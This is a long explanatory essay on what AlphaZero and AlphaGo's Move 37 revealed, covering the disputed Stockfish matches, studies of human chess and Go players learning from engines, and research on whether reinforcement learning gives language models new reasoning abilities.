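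The Stockfish of the time scored positions by rules that people had written, adding up points for material, king safety, pawn structure and many other features. It made up for this crude scoring by searching about 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. If the benefit of a sacrifice lay beyond the end of its search and its rules did not cover the advantage, Stockfish counted only the lost pawns, an error that came partly from the people who wrote the rules.

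The French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave noticed the same pattern in the 2017 games. He told Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, that in most of AlphaZero's wins Stockfish detected no problem for about 20 moves, and then its position quickly collapsed.

Silver did not name the game with the four pawns or say who won it, so readers can't use his account alone to find the position and check it with a newer engine. When two engines disagree, at least one is wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. AlphaZero's better overall record makes it more likely to be right, but that record is weak evidence about any single position.

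### A plan that impressed no engine

Matthew Sadler, another English grandmaster, studied thousands of AlphaZero's games for *Game Changer*, his book with Natasha Regan. He gives a more detailed example from a 2018 game in which AlphaZero played White against Stockfish. A black pawn was attacking one of AlphaZero's knights, near Black's king. On move 15, AlphaZero left the knight where it was and pushed a pawn one square at the opposite edge of the board. Sadler writes in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal* that the move took him some time to understand, "particularly as none of my engines were impressed".

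The pawn on a3 had been blocking the rook in White's left-hand corner. Once the pawn was gone, the rook could move up to a3, slide along the third row and join an attack on Black's king. Sadler worked this out himself and then checked it with AlphaZero. If Black gave the most natural reply, AlphaZero estimated its expected score at 88.7%, counting a draw as half a win.

Stockfish replied differently, with an awkward-looking queen move. AlphaZero never brought the rook across but still won in 49 moves. AlphaZero's high estimate therefore applies to a line that neither side played.

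The organisers of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC) used several openings from AlphaZero's games, including this one, in a 2019 match between Stockfish and AllieStein, which relies on a neural network. Each engine had a turn as White in this opening, but neither chose AlphaZero's plan, which Sadler felt made Black's position almost unplayable. AllieStein tried a milder version and drew. Stockfish pushed its central pawns instead and won brilliantly.

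The plan may still be as good as Sadler believes, because engines do overlook good moves. But most of the support for it comes from AlphaZero's own estimate and from Sadler, an admirer of the program who had worked closely with its makers.

Sadler was much less sure about another move. On move 10, playing Black, AlphaZero advanced a pawn to a square where White could simply take it. Sadler, who had studied the opening seriously, called this "a fall-off-your-chair moment". Like Redmond in Seoul, he held back his verdict, and for quite some time he couldn't tell whether AlphaZero rated its position as poor and was risking everything, or had found a sound idea.

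AlphaZero drew its game from this position, and in the 2019 match Black drew once and lost once. Black starts every chess game slightly worse off, so these results suggest that the move was playable but don't show that it was strong. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, also tried the move in a very fast game.

### Was Stockfish playing at full strength?

A win over Stockfish is better evidence that AlphaZero's moves were good if Stockfish was playing well. Many people doubted that Stockfish played well in the first match.

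| | Match published in 2017 | Match published in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's wins | 28 | 155 |
| Draws | 72 | 839 |
| AlphaZero's losses | 0 | 6 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
| Stockfish's computer | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored analysis | 44 processor cores |

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, sent Doggers a list of objections to the 2017 match:

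- Stockfish's programmers had put a lot of work into making it spend extra time on critical moves, which a fixed minute per move made useless.
- The version was a year old.
- It ran more search threads (parallel lines of calculation) than anyone had tested properly.
- It had far too little memory for that many threads to store and share their analysis.

ChessBase added that Stockfish had played without an opening book (a store of prepared opening moves) or its tables of solved endgames. Hikaru Nakamura, an American grandmaster, objected that AlphaZero ran on Google's supercomputer while Stockfish ran on the equivalent of his laptop.

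A newer version of Stockfish might have made a difference in one of the published games. In *AlphaZero*, a forum discussion from January 2018, Spliffjiffer, IQ and Martan examined a rook move that Stockfish made on move 49. They agreed that newer versions no longer played it, but disagreed about whether it had cost Stockfish the game. IQ argued that Black was already lost. Martan had two engines play on from a better move, and they drew.

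Silver, Hubert and colleagues answered most of these objections in their fuller paper of December 2018, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. They gave Stockfish the same number of cores as in the TCEC championship and let it manage its own time. The main opponent was still the 2016 champion version, but they also tested AlphaZero against the newest version, from January 2018, and against one with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won every match, including one that started from the opening positions of the 2016 championship.

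Romstad had predicted that more normal conditions would produce many more draws, and the share of draws did rise, from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's overall score fell from 64% to about 57%, so its lead shrank from roughly 100 Elo points to roughly 50. Other things may have changed between the two matches, but the first match probably exaggerated AlphaZero's superiority.

The hardware dispute is harder to settle. Nakamura's comparison confused training with play. AlphaZero used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate its training games, but only four in the match. Those four chips still have no exact equivalent among ordinary processors, and Romstad called the match a comparison of "apples to orangutans". The best reply is that AlphaZero also beat Stockfish in 2018 with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, which an unfair hardware advantage would have to be very large to explain.

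In 2017 AlphaZero also played smaller matches against Stockfish that started from popular human openings, and ChessBase pointed out that it lost three of them when it played Black. The worst was in a line of the Sicilian Defence, where it won 3 games, lost 7 and drew 40. In the main match, it played White in 25 of its 28 wins, an unusually lopsided split.

In Go, the 2018 version of AlphaZero won 61% of its games against AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Zero had learned from eight rotated and mirrored copies of each position, while AlphaZero didn't use these copies because the method doesn't work in chess. However, the opponent was again the version of AlphaGo Zero from early in its training, and DeepMind eventually trained it for more than four times as long.

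### How much it rediscovered

Most of what AlphaZero learned about chess was familiar. In the 2017 paper, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero had discovered all 12 of the openings most popular with human players and played each one frequently during training.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) examined whether the network had learned human chess concepts. The researchers, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took concepts that a program can calculate, such as king safety or a threat of checkmate. They then tested whether a simple formula could predict each one from the network's internal activity. They scored each formula on a scale where 1 means a perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The score for Stockfish 8's overall evaluation of a position was above 0.75, so AlphaZero's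 network contained much of the same information, although it was trained without human games or Stockfish's code.

The researchers also worked out how much each piece contributed to AlphaZero's evaluations. After about 128,000 of its million training steps, the values had settled close to the ones that beginners learn. AlphaZero also picked up ideas in a familiar order: material began to matter first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by king safety and mobility from about 32,000.

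This seems to contradict what people admired in its games. Hassabis suggested that AlphaZero benefited from not assigning values to pieces, and DeepMind's *AlphaZero*, a post about the 2018 results, says the program seems to place less value on material than human players do. But the piece values that McGrath and colleagues found are averages over many positions. A player can value pawns normally on average and still recognise a position in which four of them don't matter. The researchers also found that, late in training, Stockfish's way of scoring unequal material became harder to recover from the later layers of the network. AlphaZero's sacrifices may therefore reflect skill at recognising exceptions more than a different view of what pieces are worth.

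The method can show that the network contains information about a concept, but not that AlphaZero uses that information to choose moves. The formula may also have picked up something that tends to accompany the concept, rather than the concept itself. And the researchers could test only for concepts that humans already had.

Kramnik came to think that AlphaZero gives weight to some patterns that make little sense to humans. He told Doggers, in *How AlphaZero Learns Chess*, that these patterns probably do make sense, because the program is so strong. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) supports the first claim, since it reports features in AlphaZero's games that human games lack. Kramnik bases the second claim on AlphaZero's results, but a strong player can have useless habits as long as they seldom lead to a loss.

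Some of AlphaZero's preferences also varied from one training run to the next. McGrath and colleagues compared four runs on the Ruy Lopez, a famous opening. Black's two main replies on the third move are the traditional 3...a6 and 3...Nf6, the Berlin Defence, which players long considered slightly worse until Kramnik made it popular.

| Training run | Prior for 3...a6 | Prior for 3...Nf6 |
|---|---|---|
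| First | 89.2% | 5.5% |
| Second | 2.0% | 92.8% |
| Third | 4.6% | 88.9% |
| Fourth | 85.8% | 7.7% |

The two moves are about equally good, so a small difference early in training may have decided which one each run came to prefer. The first run alone might suggest that the Berlin Defence is weak, and the second alone that Kramnik was right to play it. An odd preference in a single trained copy may likewise be an accident of that copy's training.

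### What one AlphaZero missed and a team found

AlphaZero also made mistakes. *Diversifying AI* (Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues, 2023) tested a retrained, smaller-scale copy of it on sets of puzzles that people had composed or collected because they fool engines. With a million simulations per position, the copy solved about 12% of the Challenge set and 4% of the Penrose set.

The Penrose set is named after the physicist Roger Penrose. In his best-known position, White can draw by moving the king only between white squares, and any other move loses. AlphaZero's network at first rated the position as a win for White, but after the search, the program rated it as a loss. Humans can solve most puzzles of this kind, although they are much weaker players.

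The researchers then let AlphaZero start some of its training games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions. Its scores rose to 76% on the Challenge set and 96% on the Penrose set, so the method could learn to solve most of these puzzles. AlphaZero had failed earlier because its ordinary games almost never led to such positions. KataGo probably misjudged rings of stones for the same reason. But what AlphaZero learned didn't transfer well to other positions. When the researchers trained it on one Penrose position and tested it on a different one, it solved only about 12%.

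The main experiment used a team of ten AlphaZero players that shared one network, which was given a label for the player it was acting as. Nine of the players received a small extra reward for placing their pieces differently from their teammates, while the tenth, the main player, was trained only to win. The team played no more training games in total than a single AlphaZero would.

The players developed different styles. One castled (moved its king to safety behind its pawns) later than the others, and another preferred to place a bishop on the long diagonal. Together they solved more puzzles than the main player alone, including two Penrose positions known to be hard for engines. A varied team also did better than a single player making several attempts.

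The team had to give one answer, though, and it often failed to pick the player that was right. Zahavy and colleagues tried several rules for choosing, mostly based on how highly each player rated its own move. With the rule they used, the full-sized team solved about 9% more puzzles than the main player on one collection of 200. On the Challenge set, at least one player found the answer to about 11% more puzzles than the main player did, but the rule gave no improvement because it didn't pick the right player.

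Variety also helped in ordinary games. The main player was about 30 Elo points stronger than a single AlphaZero, and the team was about 50 points stronger when it chose a player for each opening. It based that choice on each player's results in hundreds of other games from the same opening. No such results exist for a move played for the first time.

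## Can people learn the reasons behind such moves?

A machine's move may look strange because people have never studied it, or because no amount of study would let them see why it works. If it is only unfamiliar, it should stop looking strange with teaching and practice. People often cite Move 37 as an example of knowledge beyond human reach. Chess and Go players have now spent years learning from engines, which provides some evidence of how much people can learn from them.

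### Reasons that are hard to put into words

The LessWrong discussion of Move 37 started when someone who had never played Go asked for an explanation of the move. They were willing to study for up to eight hours and offered $50 to $100 for a thorough written account. They expected most machine strategies to be explainable, because people had been able to follow nearly all the ones discovered so far, and Move 37 was the closest thing to an exception they could find.

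The request included a test. Someone who understood Move 37 should be able to pick out, from a series of similar boards, the ones where such a move is good, and explain the choice.

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks Move 37 is hard to explain because it rests on an intuitive preference for certain shapes, which he doubts anyone can usefully put into words. An explanation might stop people asking without giving them the real reason. But he doesn't think the move is beyond humans. Top professionals also use intuition to find moves that strong amateurs would not consider, and he sees Move 37 as the same kind of move. If professionals now judge such exchanges differently, he thinks it is mostly because practice with engines and against modern opponents has changed their intuition.

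The two positions are compatible, because a professional could pick out the right boards without being able to say how, just as people recognise a voice they cannot describe. We would have good reason to think the move is beyond human understanding only if professionals still picked the wrong boards after long study.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, points out that newer models can explain their reasoning in English. AlphaGo and KataGo produce only moves and numbers. A language model could write a fluent account of Move 37, but the account would be a good explanation only if people who read it then did better on the test.

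### Extracting ideas from AlphaZero

The closest thing to such a test comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to find ideas that AlphaZero had and humans lacked, and to teach them to four top grandmasters. The paper is the journal version of their 2023 release, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*.

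The researchers define a concept as a unit of knowledge that one player can teach another to help with a task. When AlphaZero evaluates a position, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. They assume that a concept corresponds to a list of weights, **v**. Multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present.

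To find the weights without human labels, they compared lines of play in AlphaZero's search. From a given position, the search prefers one line and rejects others. Writing z⁺ for the activations along the preferred line and z⁻ for those along a rejected one, the researchers looked for the **v** that solves this problem:

**minimise ‖v‖₁, subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t**

The constraint requires the concept to score at least as high at each step of the preferred line as at the same step of the rejected one. The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the total size of the weights, ignoring minus signs. Keeping it small pushes most of the weights to zero, which removes irrelevant information. For a plan that works by avoiding something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

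This produces many candidates, most of them useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in three ways:

- **Late learning.** They worked with positions in which AlphaZero disagreed with a version of itself that was 75 Elo points weaker, because ideas that separate the two are probably ones it learned late.
- **Teachability.** They took an early copy of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in a concept's positions, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This step removed 97.6% of the candidates.
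- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each **v** from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed another 27.1%.

Out of 1,000 candidates, 17 or 18 would survive the last two filters.

The novelty filter compares games, so it may count an idea as new when grandmasters know it but seldom play it because it is risky or hard to calculate at the board. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for human concepts, such as control of the centre, in another strong chess network. They detected these concepts with up to 85% accuracy in the early layers but only 50–65% in the deeper ones. The deeper layers may therefore contain something people have no name for, though people might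 still be able to learn it.

### What the grandmasters learned

According to Lichess' *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post about the study, the four grandmasters were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them worked through three phases:

1. They solved four puzzles for each of three or four concepts.
2. They saw the same puzzles again, with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated.
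3. They solved new puzzles for the same concepts.

Each grandmaster saw 36 to 48 puzzles, which seems to include the repeats in the second phase. The researchers never named or described the concepts, so the grandmasters had to learn from examples alone. A puzzle counted as solved if the grandmaster chose AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
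| First | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Second | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| Third | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Fourth | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

All four improved, but the numbers are small. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, for an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give this average a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. If each concept counts as one observation, eight rises and two falls with a net gain of 11 puzzles can't have a standard error much below 0.3. The gain is probably still more than luck, but the evidence is weaker than the published standard error implies.

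A more serious problem is that the researchers describe no control group of grandmasters. They acknowledge that the second phase may have primed the participants to look for complicated, counterintuitive moves in general. After a dozen puzzles with surprising answers, a grandmaster might stop trusting the natural move. The researchers reply that players of this level already search for unusual ideas routinely, which makes priming less likely but doesn't rule it out.

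When the researchers taught the early copy of AlphaZero, they did compare training on a concept's positions with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The copy learned the concept faster from the concept's positions. But those positions also improved its play in random positions, so part of what it learned was general. Part of what the grandmasters learned may also have been general.

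Each grandmaster studied different concepts, so the researchers could have used them as controls for one another. In the third phase, each grandmaster could also have solved puzzles for a concept that only another had studied. If they had improved just as much on those puzzles, priming would be the better explanation.

### Why the bishop goes to g5 first

In one puzzle, White is choosing its ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural choice that brings out a piece and helps control the centre. AlphaZero moves the bishop two squares further, to g5. Black drives it away by pushing a pawn from h7 to h6, and the bishop retreats to e3. Each side has spent one extra move, so the only difference from the grandmaster's position is that Black's pawn is now on h6.

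That difference matters a few moves later, in a line that AlphaZero calculated. The players exchange knights in the centre and White's queen captures a pawn on d4. Black then moves a knight to g4, which uncovers an attack on the queen. White captures the knight, lets Black take the queen, and recaptures with the bishop. White has given up a queen, worth 9 points, for a knight, a bishop and a pawn, worth 7. If Black's pawn is on h6, Black's king is vulnerable and White is better, but otherwise White is lost.

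Schut and colleagues acknowledge that provoking a weakness is a familiar idea in chess, but they think using it to prepare a queen sacrifice for long-term advantage may be new. The Lichess blogger questions whether the grandmasters lacked the concept at all, arguing that strong players often see the right idea but reject it because they miss a crucial move further on. In this position, they would have to find the queen sacrifice and notice that it works only with the pawn on h6. A grandmaster who understood the concept as well as AlphaZero could still miss this by calculating less well.

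This is a good reason to doubt that the concept was new, but it doesn't explain why the scores went up. The grandmaster who studied this concept went from solving none of four puzzles to solving two of four. A few examples are unlikely to have made a grandmaster calculate better, so they probably changed which moves the grandmaster considered, through either learning or priming.

The researchers couldn't say exactly what the concept was. In another puzzle for it, White moves the queen to d2 to prepare a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. The researchers concede that it may not be clear what unites the two positions. They describe the common idea as exploiting the opponent's weaknesses for strategic ends, often by improving the placement of one's own pieces, but that could apply to many chess moves. If the grandmaster did learn the concept, he or she learned it without a useful description,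 which is how Wu expects players to learn moves like Move 37.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) used KataGo to grade 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They scored each move as 100 minus the number of percentage points it took off the player's estimated chance of winning. Move quality changed little for the first 66 years, then rose after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong engines became available.

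The rise was about 0.6 percentage points per move, after adjusting for the player and the stage of the game. The researchers graded only the first 60 moves, 30 by each player, so a player's total gain was roughly 18 percentage points. In an even game, that equals about one point on the board. By comparison, Shin Jinseo lost about seven points to KataGo in an exceptionally well-played game.

Nearly all the gain came from ordinary moves, so novelty played only a small direct role, although the paper's title credits it. In each game, the researchers identified the first move that produced a sequence not already in their records. Before the engines, such moves scored 0.61 points lower than other moves, and afterwards only 0.09 lower. Since each game has only one such move, this extra improvement over other moves adds less than 0.01 points to the average over 60 moves.

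Players may just have memorised what the engines recommend. Shin and colleagues tested this in several ways and concluded that memorisation could not be the whole explanation. A competitive player who blogs as tuesdaybornwhale disagreed in *Can superhuman AI help us improve?* (September 2025), arguing mainly that Go players memorise local patterns, called joseki, rather than whole boards. These patterns cover the corners and sides, and hardly affect one another early in the game. In one of the blogger's own games, the position by move 7 was not in a database of 80,000 games, but both players used only memorised local moves until move 36.

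| Test | Result after the engines appeared | The blogger's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the 40% or so of moves that matched KataGo's first choice | Quality still rose | Early positions usually have more than ten moves that are about equally good, and players know many of them |
| Look only at moves after the 20th, when almost every whole-board position is new | Quality still rose, up to move 50 | Players are still following memorised local patterns |
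| Look only at replies to an opponent who departed from KataGo's choice | Quality still rose | The opponent's move is often familiar too |

The objections are persuasive, because all three tests rely on the assumption that players can't have prepared for a new board. But the objections show only that memorisation could explain the improvement. Players still have to choose which memorised pattern suits the rest of the board, and they may have become better at choosing.

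The blogger goes further and argues that professionals have not improved at the stage of the game that matters. An earlier analysis by some of the same researchers found no improvement after move 60, and most games are decided after that. But, as the blogger acknowledges, mistakes hardly change the win rate once one player is well ahead, so an improvement late in a game would be hard to detect. Grading the later moves by points lost would be a better test.

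### More complicated games

A newer study, *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026), covers more of the game. It measured "strategic tension" over the first 200 moves of professional games played from 1980 to 2026. Tension is high when the fate of many parts of the board depends on the same few moves, and low when players can settle each part separately.

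To measure tension, the researchers had KataGo predict who would end up controlling each point. They added a stone at random, many times over, and recorded how the predictions changed for each group of stones and each unsettled area. They linked the groups and areas whose predictions changed together, with stronger links between those close to each other. The tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of links, a standard measure of how strongly a network is connected.

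Professional games became more tense and closer to those of engines. Players getting stronger is unlikely to explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as rank rises. Beginners' games are full of crowded local fights, while modern professionals leave more of the whole board unsettled.

The timing makes it harder to credit AlphaGo with all of this. Tension began to rise around 2008, peaked between 2016 and 2019, and then settled above its earlier level. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise with the first programs to use Monte Carlo tree search, such as Crazy Stone. But those programs were much weaker than professionals, who had little reason to copy them, so something else probably started the trend.

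Higher tension is also a change of style and does not necessarily mean better play. In balanced positions, professionals make more errors as fights accumulate towards the end of the middle game, while the engines' error rates stay low. The researchers conclude that humans have learned to play more complex positions but still have more difficulty with them than engines do. Players could also have reached such positions by copying openings, without understanding how to continue.

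### Training with engines

According to the Yangcheng Evening News (羊城晚报), professionals now spend hours a day playing against engines and analysing games with them, and Shin Jinseo spends more than ten hours. Professionals can also play the engine Fine Art online with a two-stone handicap in their favour. It still wins about 90% of those games, an American Go teacher told Lantz.

羊城晚报 reports that Shin Jinseo's moves match the engine's recommendation 37.5% of the time, compared with an average of 28.5%. Live in the Future attributes the average to a 2022 study by the Korean Baduk League ("baduk" is the Korean name for Go).

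These percentages depend heavily on how researchers count. In the data that Shin and colleagues used, about 40% of professionals' moves matched KataGo's first choice, higher than Shin Jinseo's figure, but they looked only at the first 60 moves, where memorised patterns help most. A match also doesn't show whether the player understood the move, and a different move may be just as good.

Lee Sedol is more impressed by the results. *알파고 이후 AI 고도화… 쓸수록 새로운 '인간의 수' 나온다* (장, 2026) reports that he described the gap in strength between himself and Shin Jinseo as that between heaven and earth. He also said Go had shown that people improve quickly as they come to understand AI and learn from it. But Shin is the best player of a generation that trained with engines, so his strength doesn't show how much a typical professional gains. In an earlier interview, Mok Jin-seok, then head coach of the South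 Korean national team, said that players had to accept AI "and make it their own", according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo*. He also said that Shin seemed to absorb its moves better than other professionals.

Wu thinks engines help professionals mainly by giving them fast, consistent feedback on their mistakes. He considers the large changes in popular openings less important, because a small advantage from the opening is easily lost in the rest of a human game.

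How much players learn from an engine's feedback depends on how they use it. A commenter on Karlsson's blog, an amateur dan player, says that casual players mostly look for the moves where their win rate dropped. Strong players such as Michael Redmond explore the engine's alternatives in depth. But having the answer always available also makes it tempting not to think. tuesdaybornwhale says they have to resist this whenever the engine is on, and Nordic Go Dojo's *Impact of Go AI on the Professional Go World* describes its writer sometimes feeling the urge to check the engine's move during training games to avoid the hard work. Players can also overestimate how much they have learned, because recognising a good move once an engine has shown it is much easier than finding one.

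Players can copy an opening successfully without understanding it. In the LessWrong discussion, one amateur said some older variations had practically disappeared at their level. Those variations didn't lose games, but players had heard they were now bad and lacked the skill to see why. A copied pattern fails when stones elsewhere on the board make it a poor choice. Engines adjust to such differences very well, according to Wu, so a player who understands a pattern should do better in these positions than one who has only memorised it.

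Researchers could test whether players understand the reason for a move without asking them to explain their choices. They could show players pairs of positions that have the same corner but different stones elsewhere, so that the engine's usual pattern is right in one and wrong in the other. A player who has only memorised the pattern will play it in both. A similar test for Move 37 could use pairs of boards with a lone stone on the fourth line, where a shoulder hit like Move 37 works on one board and fails on the other.

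## What does the move show about reinforcement learning beyond board games?

People often cite move 37 as evidence that reinforcement learning can find things that imitation cannot. In his 2019 interview with MIT Technology Review, Silver said that supervised learning starts with everything humans know and tries to make a computer do things the same way. He said a system that uses reinforcement learning instead works out for itself how to reach its goal, through "a million mini-discoveries".

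In early 2025, Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, used "Move 37" as a general term for the moment when an AI learning by trial and error discovers something new and surprising that turns out to be brilliant, even to experts. He wrote that "you can't get there by expert imitation" and thought only large-scale reinforcement learning could produce such moments.

Silver and Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, made the fullest case for this view in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argue that imitation can reproduce many human abilities but probably can't go far beyond them, because new theorems and inventions are not in the human data. Imitation also passes on errors. A system that learned physics from experts 300 years ago would have reasoned as Newton did, and people got past Newton only by testing ideas against the world. Silver's new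 company is pursuing this idea by training its system with no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, a page by Sequoia Capital, one of its investors.

Move 37 shows only that AlphaGo's combination of methods could go beyond its human examples, not which method was essential. AlphaGo's imitation network gave the move, at P10, a very low probability, so a program that always played that network's most probable move would not have chosen it. But AlphaGo also searched ahead, and it evaluated positions partly with playouts that followed patterns from human games. DeepMind did not report in either of its two papers whether a version with the same search but no reinforcement learning would have found P10.

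Silver and Sutton's main recent example, DeepMind's AlphaProof, also learned from both human and machine-generated proofs. The program, which reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by humans. It then generated about 100 million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

### Creative in what sense?

In Kohs's documentary, Lee says he had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities. Move 37 changed his mind, and he called the program creative. Silver used the word too, because the move was outside the way humans had expected Go to be played. Both men were comparing the move with human expectations, and by that standard it would be less creative today, when professionals have seen many like it.

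The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden distinguished between exploring a fixed space of possibilities and changing the space itself. If the rules of Go define the space, move 37 was exploration, because P10 was a legal move long before AlphaGo and AlphaGo was pursuing the game's usual goal. The web page *Move 37* attributes a similar view to the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who stresses that Go is a closed game with a given goal. But "the space" could also mean the accepted ways of playing Go, which AlphaGo arguably helped to change.

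Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, built a test for language models based on Boden's distinction. They used reinforcement learning to train models to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside a container. The trained models did fairly well on harder versions of the same problems and on problems that combined skills they had learned separately. They still did badly on problems that needed a different kind of solution, such as recognising a special starting position from which the ball repeats its path forever.

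### What Go made easy

Go has exact rules. Eric Jang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Go programs train with the Tromp-Taylor version because it leaves nothing to interpretation. A program can simulate the game perfectly, since a practice game follows the same rules as a real one. Each game has a clear winner, and a player can examine many continuations before choosing a move. Few other activities have all of these features.

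| What helped in Go | Formal proofs | Software | Health advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules | Yes | For the programming language, but not for what the user wants | No |
| A perfect simulator | Yes, a program checks every step | Partly, because test conditions differ from real use | No |
| An unambiguous result | Yes, the checker accepts or rejects the proof | Tests pass or fail, but can miss faults | No, only signals such as sleep or heart rate |
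| Search before acting | Yes | Usually | Only as far as predictions are reliable |

Silver and Sutton acknowledge that earlier game-playing systems did not progress from closed problems to open-ended ones. They propose that future systems learn from measurable consequences in the real world. A health assistant, for example, could receive rewards for improvements in a user's resting heart rate, sleep and activity.

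This supplies a result to learn from, but not a simulator to practice in. AlphaGo played 30 million games to train one network, and its losses harmed nobody. A health assistant can't learn by giving people 30 million pieces of bad advice, because the advice could harm them. Silver and Sutton suggest that such a system could learn a model of the world and plan with it. But a learned model contains errors, and searching for the action with the best predicted result tends to find actions whose results the model overestimates. The adversary that beat KataGo exploited such errors.

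Language models are also harder to train from scratch with reinforcement learning. A Go player chooses among at most 361 points, while a language model chooses among tens of thousands of words and word fragments, called tokens, and may do so thousands of times in a single answer. A model that started with random text would almost never produce a correct solution to reward. Developers therefore usually start from a model that has already learned to predict human writing, whereas AlphaZero needed no human examples. According to RLHF Book's *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, this approach seems to have worked well for reasoning only since about 2024, when the starting models had become good enough.

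### New abilities or better use of old ones?

Developers start from a base model, give it problems with answers that a program can check, such as sums or programming tasks, and reward it for correct answers. In his review of 2025, quoted in Willison (2025), Karpathy says models trained this way "spontaneously develop strategies" that look like reasoning. Researchers disagree about whether these strategies are new or were already in the base model.

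A common training method, GRPO, has the model answer the same problem several times. Each correct answer scores 1 and each wrong one 0. The method then calculates

**(score − average score) / standard deviation of the scores**

and makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely. If two of eight answers are correct, the average is 0.25. Each correct answer gets about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every answer equals the average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

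Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after such training on mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. They gave each model up to 1,024 tries at a problem and counted it as solved if any try succeeded. The trained models did better with one try, but the base models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many. The results for one model on a set of hard mathematics problems are typical:

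| Stage of training | Solved with one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After 150 steps | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| After 300 steps | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Reinforcement learning nearly tripled the model's success rate on a single try but slightly reduced the range of problems it could solve at all. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the models better at producing solutions they could already reach.

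In the same study, imitation did widen the range of problems a model could solve. A model trained on a stronger model's written solutions solved problems that its base model could not. This is almost the reverse of the strong claim about Move 37, although the stronger model's training included reinforcement learning, which may have given it some of those abilities.

The same test gives different results for Move 37 depending on how many tries are allowed. If AlphaGo's imitation network had picked moves at random according to its probabilities, it would have had about a 10% chance of producing P10 at least once in 1,024 tries, so the move would probably count as a new discovery. In 30,000 tries the chance would have been about 95%, and the move would probably count as one the network could already produce. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that random typing would eventually produce any answer,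 and they chose limits that are practical today. But a player gets only one try at each move, so a network that produces P10 once in 10,000 tries can't use it unless something else identifies it as good.

### The evidence from 2026

Several later studies support the finding by Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school-level problems that a small model got right only after training. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 tries at each. However, the study also found that longer training modestly improved reasoning. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), training raised a larger model's score by 2.1 percentage points with one try per problem, but the base model solved more problems than the trained one when both had 64 tries. This was a low-budget test of a single training run, so it adds only a little evidence.

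Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, notes that part of the gain may have nothing to do with reasoning, because models that write out long chains of reasoning often reach their length limit before they answer. Yang compared 20 publicly released models with their starting models and split each gain into three parts: finishing in time, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model had got wrong in all eight finished attempts. When length limits were tight, finishing in time accounted for 82% of the change. The third part never added more than 2.1 percentage points.

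Even those few new solutions were mostly doubtful. Yang checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and only about five (3.5%) held up when the models tried again or someone read the solutions. But all 20 models were fairly small by current standards, and eight tries per problem are too few to learn much about very rare solutions.

Other researchers have produced clear gains by giving the model something to learn from when all its answers are wrong. Sun and colleagues used puzzles in a programming language they had invented, so the model could not have seen solutions before. The starting model failed every puzzle in the test set, even with 128 tries at each. Ordinary reinforcement learning did not help, because there were no successes to reward. The researchers then gave partial credit for programs that passed some of a puzzle's test cases, and later switched to rewarding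 only complete solutions. The model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles for about 450 steps, then improved abruptly and eventually solved all of them.

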